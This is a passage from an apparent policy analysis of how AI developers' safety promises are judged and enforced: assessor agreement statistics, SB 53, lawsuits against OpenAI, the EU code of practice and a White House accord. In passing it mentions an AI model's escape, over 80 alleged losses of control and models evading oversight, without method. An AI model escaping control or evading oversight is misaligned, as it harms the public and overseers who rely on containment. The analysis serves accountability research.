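| GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards | Meaning, then facts | Unresolved after ten months | Two outside analysts, who sided with the critics |
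| Astra's risk tiers | Which rule | Unresolved after three months | No clear outside verdict |
| The Hugging Face escape | None about the escape itself | About two weeks from OpenAI's announcement to the states' letter | OpenAI and attorneys general from both parties |

The disputes over missing cards became much weaker once the companies published the cards, while the Codex dispute had no similar endpoint. That is consistent with clearer duties producing shorter disputes. But the length of a dispute also depends on how persistent the accusers are and whether a company can easily satisfy them. A company can publish a late card with little difficulty, whereas accepting the Midas Project's reading of the Codex rule would have meant admitting a possible violation of state law. The Astra dispute is also too recent to compare fairly with the others.

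There is less evidence about whether neutral people reached the same verdict, because few of those who gave one were neutral. PauseAI campaigns against the kind of development that Google does, and Barak and Marks worked for xAI's rivals. Mowshowitz and Adler had less at stake in the Codex case, and they agreed with each other about a clause that OpenAI called ambiguous. But they were only two people, they knew which company they were judging, and the Midas Project reported their conclusions in support of its own accusation.

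## Measuring whether independent assessors agree

An assessor is an outside organisation or researcher that grades developers' frameworks or conduct. Assessors read documents that customers and investors rarely open, and they usually don't sell AI models themselves. If assessors agree about a developer, people who know less about it could at least adopt their verdict; otherwise, those people will probably disagree too. Three assessors have graded the same five developers, so their results can be compared, although they graded overall quality rather than particular breaches.

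### How to measure agreement

Suppose assessors A and B each look at the same 100 acts by AI developers and decide which were breaches.

| | B: breach | B: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: breach | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no breach | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They gave the same answer about 85 of the 100 acts, so their raw agreement is 85 per cent. Two people who both consider most acts innocent will often agree by chance. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "breach" 1.5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.15) and both say "no breach" 76.5 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.85), for a total of 78 per cent.

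Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. It is low because at least one assessor saw a breach in 20 of the acts, but both saw one in only five of those. A developer thinking of breaking a promise cares about those 20 acts, since nobody would have punished the other 80.

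Kappa also depends on how common breaches are. If A and B had each called half of the acts breaches, the same raw agreement of 85 per cent would have given a kappa of 0.70. It is therefore best to publish the whole table.

Most assessors of AI developers publish scores instead of verdicts. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two assessors place the companies. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, then

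ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

A rank correlation equals 1 when two assessors rank the companies in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. It doesn't measure how strict the assessors are, so two assessors could have a perfect rank correlation even if one thought every company was adequate and the other thought none was.

### Five developers in three different orders

The three assessors are SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The table shows their overall scores for the developers they have in common. The institute's scores are grade averages, with an A worth 4.

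| Developer | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 |

The rank correlation is 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.9 between the institute and each of the others. These correlations are high, but they are based on only five companies. Two random orderings of five companies would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time, and at least 0.9 about 4 per cent of the time.

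Much of the agreement is about the extremes. All three assessors put Anthropic first and xAI last, but each ranked the three companies in between differently. The result is also sensitive to small changes. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored xAI slightly above Meta, at 1.17 to 1.10. Using that edition, which is closer in date to SaferAI's study, lowers the institute's correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7.

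The assessors are not fully independent either. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and used AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research. The institute's own panel did all the grading, but assessors who share evidence will also share its mistakes, so their agreement is less informative than if they had worked separately. SaferAI also discloses in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve companies it graded.

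### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but noted that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. (The scorecard of 13 July 2025 has Google DeepMind at 21.) Assessors can differ like this because they grade different things, read different documents or read them at different times, or judge the same evidence differently.

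Most of this gap comes from a difference in scope. SaferAI graded only what the frameworks commit companies to do. It gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch (2025) graded what companies were doing. Google DeepMind leads there by about 16 points, with nearly eight from testing models for dangerous capabilities and nearly four from publishing and supporting safety research. SaferAI did not set out to measure either of these, and together they make up about 70 per cent of the lead.

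The ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on the category weights in SaferAI's ratings but not in AI Lab Watch's. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no choice of weights could have put Meta ahead. SaferAI gave equal weight to four areas. Meta led in three of them, and Google DeepMind led in risk treatment, which covers safeguards, by 27 per cent to 20. If risk treatment had counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would have come out narrowly ahead, so Meta's one-point lead means little.

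The evidence differed too. By the time of the institute's latest index, both companies had updated their frameworks, and the panel also saw their survey answers. SaferAI ignored other documents, partly because large companies publish more and counting those documents might have given them an unfair advantage.

The effect of assessors' judgment is harder to isolate. The best opportunity is the institute's grade for safety frameworks, which uses SaferAI's indicators but different judges. In July 2026 the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-minus, the smallest possible difference, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher. The newer frameworks might explain the reversal.

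A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given both companies a D-plus. The panel's evidence that summer included detailed scores on criteria that closely match SaferAI's. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives Meta 33 per cent and Google DeepMind 17, and its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives them 36 and 31. The equal grades could mean that the panel disagreed with those scores or thought Google DeepMind made up the difference on safeguards and governance. By December, SaferAI's score for Meta on risk identification was 23 per cent. Whether that ten-point fall in five months came from a change in Meta's framework or a stricter reading of it, it is much larger than the gap between the two companies' totals.

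SaferAI argues that these assessments complement each other because they measure different things. That is true for Meta and Google DeepMind. But a customer who saw only the headline scores would conclude from one assessor that the two companies were about equal and from another that Google DeepMind was four times as good.

### Disagreements that the final scores conceal

None of the three assessors has published how often its own judges disagreed before they settled on a score, which would be the most useful information here.

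At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them "until disagreements were minimal". This is a sensible way to produce careful scores, but because the procedure is designed to reach agreement, the final agreement can't show whether four people working independently would have given the same scores. The reviewers could also see the first scorer's answer before forming their own.

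The Future of Life Institute's published averages can hide disagreement among reviewers. A company gets a C-plus if all seven reviewers give it that grade, but also if four give it an A and three give it an F. The institute's summary shows that reviewers sometimes disagreed, for example about how to interpret a lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation there either. Because reviewers chose their own weights, even the confidential individual grades would not show whether two reviewers had disagreed about a fact or about its importance.

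AI Lab Watch had a single author, Stein-Perlman, so there was no internal disagreement to measure. Stein-Perlman describes the weights and the scores on particular criteria as "largely judgment calls" and endorses the words more than the numbers.

### The White House commitments

One study did publish its scorers' rate of agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the 16 companies that signed a set of eight promises to the US government from July 2023 onward. The promises included testing models, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated content.

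The researchers broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording of each from the original text. One asked whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats, and another whether it reported its models' limitations. With 16 companies, that made 480 decisions. The researchers used only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team then discussed their disagreements.

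OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta tied at 67 per cent, Apple came last with 13, and the average was 53. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, where eleven companies scored zero. The abstract gives the average for this promise as 17 per cent and the main text as 22.9, but only the lower figure fits the scores described for individual companies.

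The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. They don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If each researcher answered yes at about the rate found in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, which statisticians often call moderate. Both researchers belonged to the same team and used the same rubric and kind of evidence, so assessors from different teams with their own rubrics would probably have agreed less. But the team was still refining its criteria as disagreements came up, and a finished rubric might have led to more agreement.

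Vague promises were a main source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies published. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying how much was enough. The researchers rewarded any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

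Public evidence was enough to show whether a company reported what its models could do, as all 16 did, and whether it offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws. It was much less useful for judging security. A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public proof, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score the same as one that left them exposed. Except for the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence that they were keeping their pledges. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a breach, though it is a good reason to ask a company for proof.

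Some high scores are misleading too. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84 per cent. The study also could not show whether the promises had changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

### What happened with sustainability ratings

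Investors have had a similar problem for longer, with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.92 between credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

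Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, which let them estimate where the disagreement came from:

- 56 per cent came from measurement. Two agencies both graded labour practices, for instance, but one counted staff turnover and the other counted lawsuits.
- 38 per cent came from scope. One agency graded lobbying and another left it out.
- 6 per cent came from weights.

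Measurement in this sense covers differences in both evidence and judgment. If AI assessors resembled these agencies, having them all grade the same things would remove less than half of their disagreement, and agreeing on the weights would remove very little. Scope seems to matter more than that for Google DeepMind and Meta, but that is only one pair of companies.

The AI assessors appear to agree more closely than the sustainability agencies did. The ordinary correlations between their scores, which reflect the size of the gaps as well as the order, range from 0.72 to 0.94. But assessors can agree much more easily about five companies with a clear leader and a clear laggard than about 924 companies, many of them similar.

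Two other findings bear on how people would judge a broken pledge. The agencies did not fully agree even about facts that anyone could look up. The correlation was 0.92 for whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, but only 0.59 for whether it had separate people as chief executive and chair. Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency which rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in the others. Something similar could happen with AI developers, since an assessor who already distrusts a company may be more likely than one who admires it to read an ambiguous clause against it.

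### Testing agreement about a particular breach

Assessors who disagree about a developer's overall quality may still agree that it broke a particular promise. Two merchants could disagree about how well an agent sells flax, yet both stop dealing with him after he steals a cargo. Assessors who agree about overall quality may also disagree about a particular promise. All three assessors put xAI last of the five, but they might have disagreed about its claim that the honesty limit did not apply to Grok Code Fast 1.

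The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison of two assessors' verdicts on a single promise. Of the original sixteen signatories, SaferAI passed ten and The Midas Project (2025) passed six. If SaferAI also passed all six of those, the assessors agree on twelve companies, which gives a raw agreement of 75 per cent and a kappa of about 0.53.

That is close to the estimate for the White House study, but the disagreement has a simpler explanation. SaferAI checked only for a published framework, while the Midas Project checked the whole pledge. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since xAI had published only a draft when the Midas Project reported. The two organisations might have agreed almost completely if they had applied the same criterion at the same time.

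A direct test would remove these complications by giving several assessors the same incidents to judge. Each would receive the promise as it was worded at the time of the incident and an agreed account of what the company did, with the company's name removed. They would work separately and answer "breach", "no breach" or "the text does not settle it". The organisers would publish every answer the assessors gave before discussing the incidents.

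Anonymising the incidents would be difficult, because anyone who follows the industry would recognise the Hugging Face escape. The organisers could change the details, or give half the assessors a version in which a different company had done the same thing. If the verdicts changed with the name, the assessors would be judging the company as well as its conduct. The set should also include ordinary releases that nobody complained about, since scandals alone would not show how assessors judge ordinary conduct.

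Asking each assessor to predict the others' answers would also be useful, because in Hadfield and Weingast's model, people who agree still hesitate to act if they don't expect others to agree with them.

The test would need more cases than the public record easily provides. If assessors agreed on 75 per cent of 40 incidents and found breaches in about half, the margin of error on kappa would be roughly 0.27 either way, so a kappa of 0.5 could reflect anything from poor to very good agreement. Halving the margin would take about 160 incidents, many of which would have to be invented for the test.

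Nobody appears to have published such a test by early December 2026. The White House study comes closest, because two people answered the same questions separately and reported how often they differed. But they belonged to the same team and knew which company they were grading. They were also deciding whether public documents proved that a company had kept a promise, not whether a known act had broken it.

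## Holding each developer to its own words

Assessors weigh safety practices differently, but none of them would defend a company by arguing that promises don't matter. Enforcement may therefore not require uniform rules. People who disagree about how an AI developer should behave may still agree that it should keep its promises, and they could then punish a broken promise even if every developer had promised something different.

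### A rule that everyone already has

Suppose ten agents work in the same market and each posts his own terms. One promises never to sell to relatives, another to sell within thirty days, and another to send accounts every month. The merchants disagree about which terms matter, but they can still compare each agent's conduct with his own terms, and they all object to an agent who breaks them.

Holding each developer to its own words avoids some problems with a common safety rule. People can judge whether a developer kept its word without knowing how dangerous its model is or how many days of testing are enough. The developer can't easily call a standard it wrote unfair. Developers can also try different rules while nobody knows which ones work.

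People with no interest in a particular pledge may still care whether the developer keeps its word. A customer who uses a model to draft contracts gains little from a rule about biological weapons. But the customer also relies on what the developer says about data security, and a company that drops one costly promise may drop another. The customer's private standard could therefore overlap more with "keep your word" than with the safety rule itself, and in Hadfield and Weingast's model a small overlap can be enough for a buyer to join a boycott. This applies less to customers with detailed contracts, who can sue over their own terms instead of relying on the company's character.

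The agreement may be shallow, though. When Bernstein asked grain traders for examples of their unwritten practices, some offered maxims such as "my word is my bond". A trader who accepts that maxim still has to work out what he promised. People disagree about whether an AI developer's "we aim to" is a promise at all, and about whether a company may withdraw a promise by giving notice. A developer that made its pledge to the whole public has nobody it can ask for release, whereas an agent can ask the merchant.

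### California's version

SB 53 makes keeping one's word a legal duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Only the attorney general can sue for it.

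The same penalty applies to a developer that doesn't publish a required document, doesn't report a safety incident, or makes certain false statements. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading claims about whether they followed their frameworks. A company that broke its framework and then announced that it had complied could therefore violate the law twice.

Neither section defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run five tests on every new model, then skips all five for three models. A court might count one failure to comply, three defective releases or fifteen missing tests, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million, $3 million or $15 million.

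It is also unclear how a court would read soft wording. A developer that promised only to "consider" outside testing may comply by considering it and deciding against it. The outcome is also unclear when a company misreads its own framework. The act excuses only reasonable, good-faith false statements, not failures to comply. On its face, the act could give a company that made an honest mistake a defence for saying it complied, yet still penalise it for not complying.

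The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. Late amendments to the bill cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that a company also risks losing the public's goodwill, which is probably worth more to it than the fine. A court ruling could therefore matter, because it would give customers, employees and investors a shared verdict. But they can't seek one themselves, and if the attorney general doesn't sue, they learn nothing about whether the company complied.

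### Misleading the public

Under consumer protection law, a company's claim that its product is safe can be deceptive if its conduct doesn't match, even if the company had no duty to make the claim.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then ordered Anthropic executives to testify, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The marketing and incident records would let the agency compare what the companies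 told the public with what happened, but a demand for documents is not a finding that anyone was deceived.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia went further on 14 October and sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, all eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, allowing harm to minors and giving consumers the wrong expectations. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

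Arizona's suit has five counts, which define a breach in different ways. Three allege deception: false statements about matters such as safety and human oversight, silence about design features that foster dependence, and a failure to secure test environments, which allegedly led to hacking that the company hid from consumers. The other two allege unfairness, one over a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and the other over unreliable medical, legal and accounting advice. A company could commit this kind of unfairness without having made any promise.

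The states sued separately because they want local juries to hear the cases. Eight juries applying eight statutes could disagree about the same public statements, so these suits may not give a scattered audience the single verdict it needs.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, relies heavily on OpenAI's assurances. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it did not follow its own internal policies. Customers could not have compared the assurances with those policies, which they had not seen. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether not disclosing the rest was a breach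 depends on what the company had led people to expect.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, so the size of the penalty here too depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

### A breach without a broken promise

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November. The Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) that the groups asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their legal theory hardly relies on the companies' promises.

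They too rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair practices as well as fraudulent ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they allege that five practices are unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe
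- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer might fail to contain

They also call the conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November.

The states accuse OpenAI of making its products sound safer than they were, while the nonprofits accuse the companies of admitting the danger and carrying on. Under the nonprofits' theory, a developer could keep all its promises and still break the law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophe.

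| Legal route | What would count as a breach | Is keeping every promise a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's compliance duty | Not following one's own published framework | Yes |
| Deception claims (states, California) | Statements or silence that misled the public | Often, but silence can mislead too |
| Unfairness claims (Arizona) | Selling a product that is dangerous or poorly tested | No |
| The nonprofits' complaint | Developing or deploying certain kinds of AI | No |

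### The same conduct, and only one breach

Suppose companies A and B each build a model that crosses a threshold for biological weapons. In its framework, Company A promises that two outside teams will each test the safeguards for at least 30 days before release. Company B promises outside testing "as appropriate". Both hire the same two teams, give them 20 days and then release their models.

Company A has broken its word, but nobody can show that Company B has. Under SB 53, only A could owe a penalty for not following its framework. A claim of unfairness based on poor testing would apply equally to both companies, because it would concern the 20 days rather than any promise.

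The different verdicts are defensible. A misled any customers who chose it because of the 30 days, while B told its customers very little and did what it said. But keeping one's word is a test of honesty, so an audience that wants less danger could punish the wrong company. A's customers would be no safer if they moved to B, and they would be rewarding worse conduct if they moved to a third company that promised "reasonable" testing and allowed only five days.

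### Why a developer might promise less

A company that expects outsiders to hold it to its words may prefer to make vague promises. Suppose a specific promise would earn company A goodwill worth $60 million, and a vague one $50 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that A will break the specific promise, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model, and a breach would cost it $200 million in lost business. The expected loss is $20 million, so the specific promise is worth only $40 million and A does better with the vague one.

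If s is the extra goodwill from being specific, q the chance of breaking the promise and L the loss from a breach, then the specific promise pays only if

s > qL.

Here the break-even loss is $100 million. If a breach cost only $50 million, the specific promise would be worth $55 million and A would make it. Harsher punishment makes companies more careful about the promises they have already made, but it can also discourage them from making clear ones. Cutting SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million weakened the law's deterrent, but it may also have made developers slightly less afraid to make specific commitments.

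The calculation treats q as fixed, but a company with more to lose would try harder to keep its promise. If the threat of losing $200 million cut the chance of a breach to 4 per cent, the specific promise would be worth $52 million, before counting the cost of the extra effort. Whether strict enforcement leads to vaguer promises depends on how much the company controls the outcome.

Anthropic's longer testing deadline and the thresholds missing from xAI's final framework both fit the example, but neither proves that fear of punishment was the cause. Anthropic gave a different reason, and xAI may have decided that its thresholds were poor measures of risk.

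The nonprofits' suit could similarly discourage warnings. If plaintiffs use a chief executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe as evidence for shutting down the company, other chief executives have a reason to keep theirs private.

### A dozen rulebooks

Anyone who wants to hold each AI developer to its own words has to learn roughly a dozen sets of rules, whereas a cotton merchant could learn one set and apply it to every mill. If all twelve frameworks were as long as the leading ones, they would total about 240 pages, and the developers keep revising them. Companies can also spread their promises over several documents, as OpenAI does.

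Most people won't read a developer's safety framework until someone accuses the developer of breaking it, and then the accuser can quote the clause. That works well when the clause can be understood on its own, as with xAI's limit on how often a model could lie, which took one sentence to explain. But a clause may depend on an exception in a footnote or a definition elsewhere in the framework, and an accuser has little reason to quote those. The audience must then read the whole document or trust someone who has.

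Each audience must also believe that the others have understood the clause. A specialist could help by publishing one reading for everyone, if every audience trusted that specialist. Asking developers to keep their word doesn't remove the need for a recognised interpreter, and may increase it, since the interpreter would have twelve texts to explain.

### Rewarding clear promises

Companies have less incentive to be vague if audiences notice the promises they keep. A watchdog that lists only breaches will rank a company that promised nothing above one that kept 19 promises out of 20. It could instead give one point for each specific promise kept, subtract two for each one broken, and give nothing for a vague promise. The company with 20 specific promises would then score 17, and the company that promised nothing would score zero. Any developer that expected to keep more than two-thirds of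 its promises would gain by making specific ones.

Developers could exploit this by making promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing their office address every year. To prevent this, the watchdog would have to give more credit for promises that reduce serious risks, which would require it to decide which risks are serious. Holding each company to its own words was supposed to avoid disagreement over that question.

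Audiences can also penalize vagueness, as SaferAI does when it scores companies. In company A's case, the vague promise stops being the better choice once criticism reduces its goodwill below $40 million. A large customer, such as a government department, could treat "as appropriate" as no promise at all when it compares bids.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they read frameworks the same way, a developer whose clause had two reasonable meanings would have to follow the stricter one. OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on ambiguity in its own text, so it would be much weaker under this rule. But neither of the two sections of SB 53 contains such a rule, and a developer could respond to one by writing clear clauses that require almost nothing.

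### How far SB 53's list of contents goes

A required minimum content would limit how much a developer could leave out. SB 53 has a list of ten topics, and a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of them:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and checking models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
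4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that it carries all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight

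The list is broad enough that a company can't satisfy it with a document about biological weapons alone, and it includes internal use, which critics of a public release might overlook. But the act only requires developers to address these subjects and lets them choose their own commitments. It doesn't specify a threshold, a minimum number of outside testers or a level of risk at which the developer must stop. Company A's 30 days and company B's "as appropriate" could both count as describing an approach to outside testing.

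An attorney general might argue that B never published a compliant framework because its wording is too vague to describe how the company approaches anything. The text could allow such a penalty for vagueness, but no court appears to have decided how much description is enough.

The Legislature presented the act as a way to increase transparency, not as a standard of care. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it wrote that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

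SB 53 is much firmer about disclosure, and it imposes some duties that developers don't set for themselves. A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outsiders took part and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Under that deadline, a dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card would mostly be about whether an experimental launch counts as deployment. If a developer redacts something, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

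The public sees less of what happens inside the companies. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to the legislative analysis, these summaries are confidential, so an employee or official might detect a breach that customers would never hear about.

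California could go further without choosing safety levels itself. It could require every framework to specify the officer who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, the number of days outside testers will have, and the deadline for warning the government of a serious danger. Each developer would still choose its own answers, so company B could write "one day" for outside testing. But it could no longer write "as appropriate", and anyone comparing its framework with company A's would see the difference before either model came out.

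## Writing one rule for all developers

California's law lets each developer set its own rules. A common standard would apply the same rules to all of them, so two companies that gave outside testers the same 20 days would get the same verdict. Whoever writes one must decide how much it should specify. The existing candidates mostly specify procedures and dates, and let each company decide how much danger is acceptable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common limit on danger based largely on a single number, and Anthropic objected to the number.

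### Europe's code of practice

The most detailed candidate is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it and took comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is law. The act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so. Signing gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act, and those that refuse must find another.

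The chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI adopted the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the common rule seems to have changed how at least one developer classifies its risks.

There are also fixed deadlines. A signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. If a model may have been involved in a serious incident, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

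- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

People could still disagree about what counts as "serious", but once they agreed, they could count the days as easily as cotton buyers do when they have a complaint about quality.

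Under the code, each signatory still defines its own tiers for a risk, decides which tiers it can accept and explains why. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models, as companies A and B did in the example about the Seoul commitments. But the AI Office reads both explanations and can challenge the weaker one.

That makes the AI Office the closest thing AI developers have to a recognised interpreter, with the EU's courts above it. The act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. By December the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short a time to show how it will read the code's softer clauses.

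The code gives customers and journalists less information than it gives the regulator. Anyone can read the code, but signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. If the Office settled a breach privately, no other audience could react to it.

### A dictionary from the Frontier Model Forum

Developers have also worked on common terms among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum published a technical report on risk categories and thresholds. It describes the dangers that frameworks usually cover and the ways a company can define a threshold, but each member still sets its own thresholds.

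The forum's guidance binds nobody, so outsiders have no violations to punish. It is more useful for defining terms. Developers need a shared meaning for phrases such as "meaningful help to a novice", as Bernstein's hay dealers did for their bales. If one company tested this on biology graduates for a day and another tested it on people with no scientific training for a month, nobody could compare the results, even if both companies had worded their thresholds identically. Agreeing on a test procedure would solve this without requiring developers to agree on how much help is too much.

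The forum's members are all on the same side of the market, which would be a weakness if the forum wrote binding rules. The cotton associations avoided this weakness.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred term for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

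The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
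3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports and oversee the fixes.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. So far, they have agreed to have controls, but not on what those controls must achieve. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

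The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force added some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

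These dates make a few breaches easy to recognise, such as a company's failure to announce a timetable by New Year's Day. The duty to hire an auditor is weaker, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive no report for three years and still have met its own deadline. The auditors may also be in place a month before the standards they are meant to check. Because those standards are internal, six auditors could apply six different ones and report that all six companies had passed.

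The companies agreed to the dates before anyone had fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American news report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but a customer deciding whether to trust a clean report would have to ask the same question.

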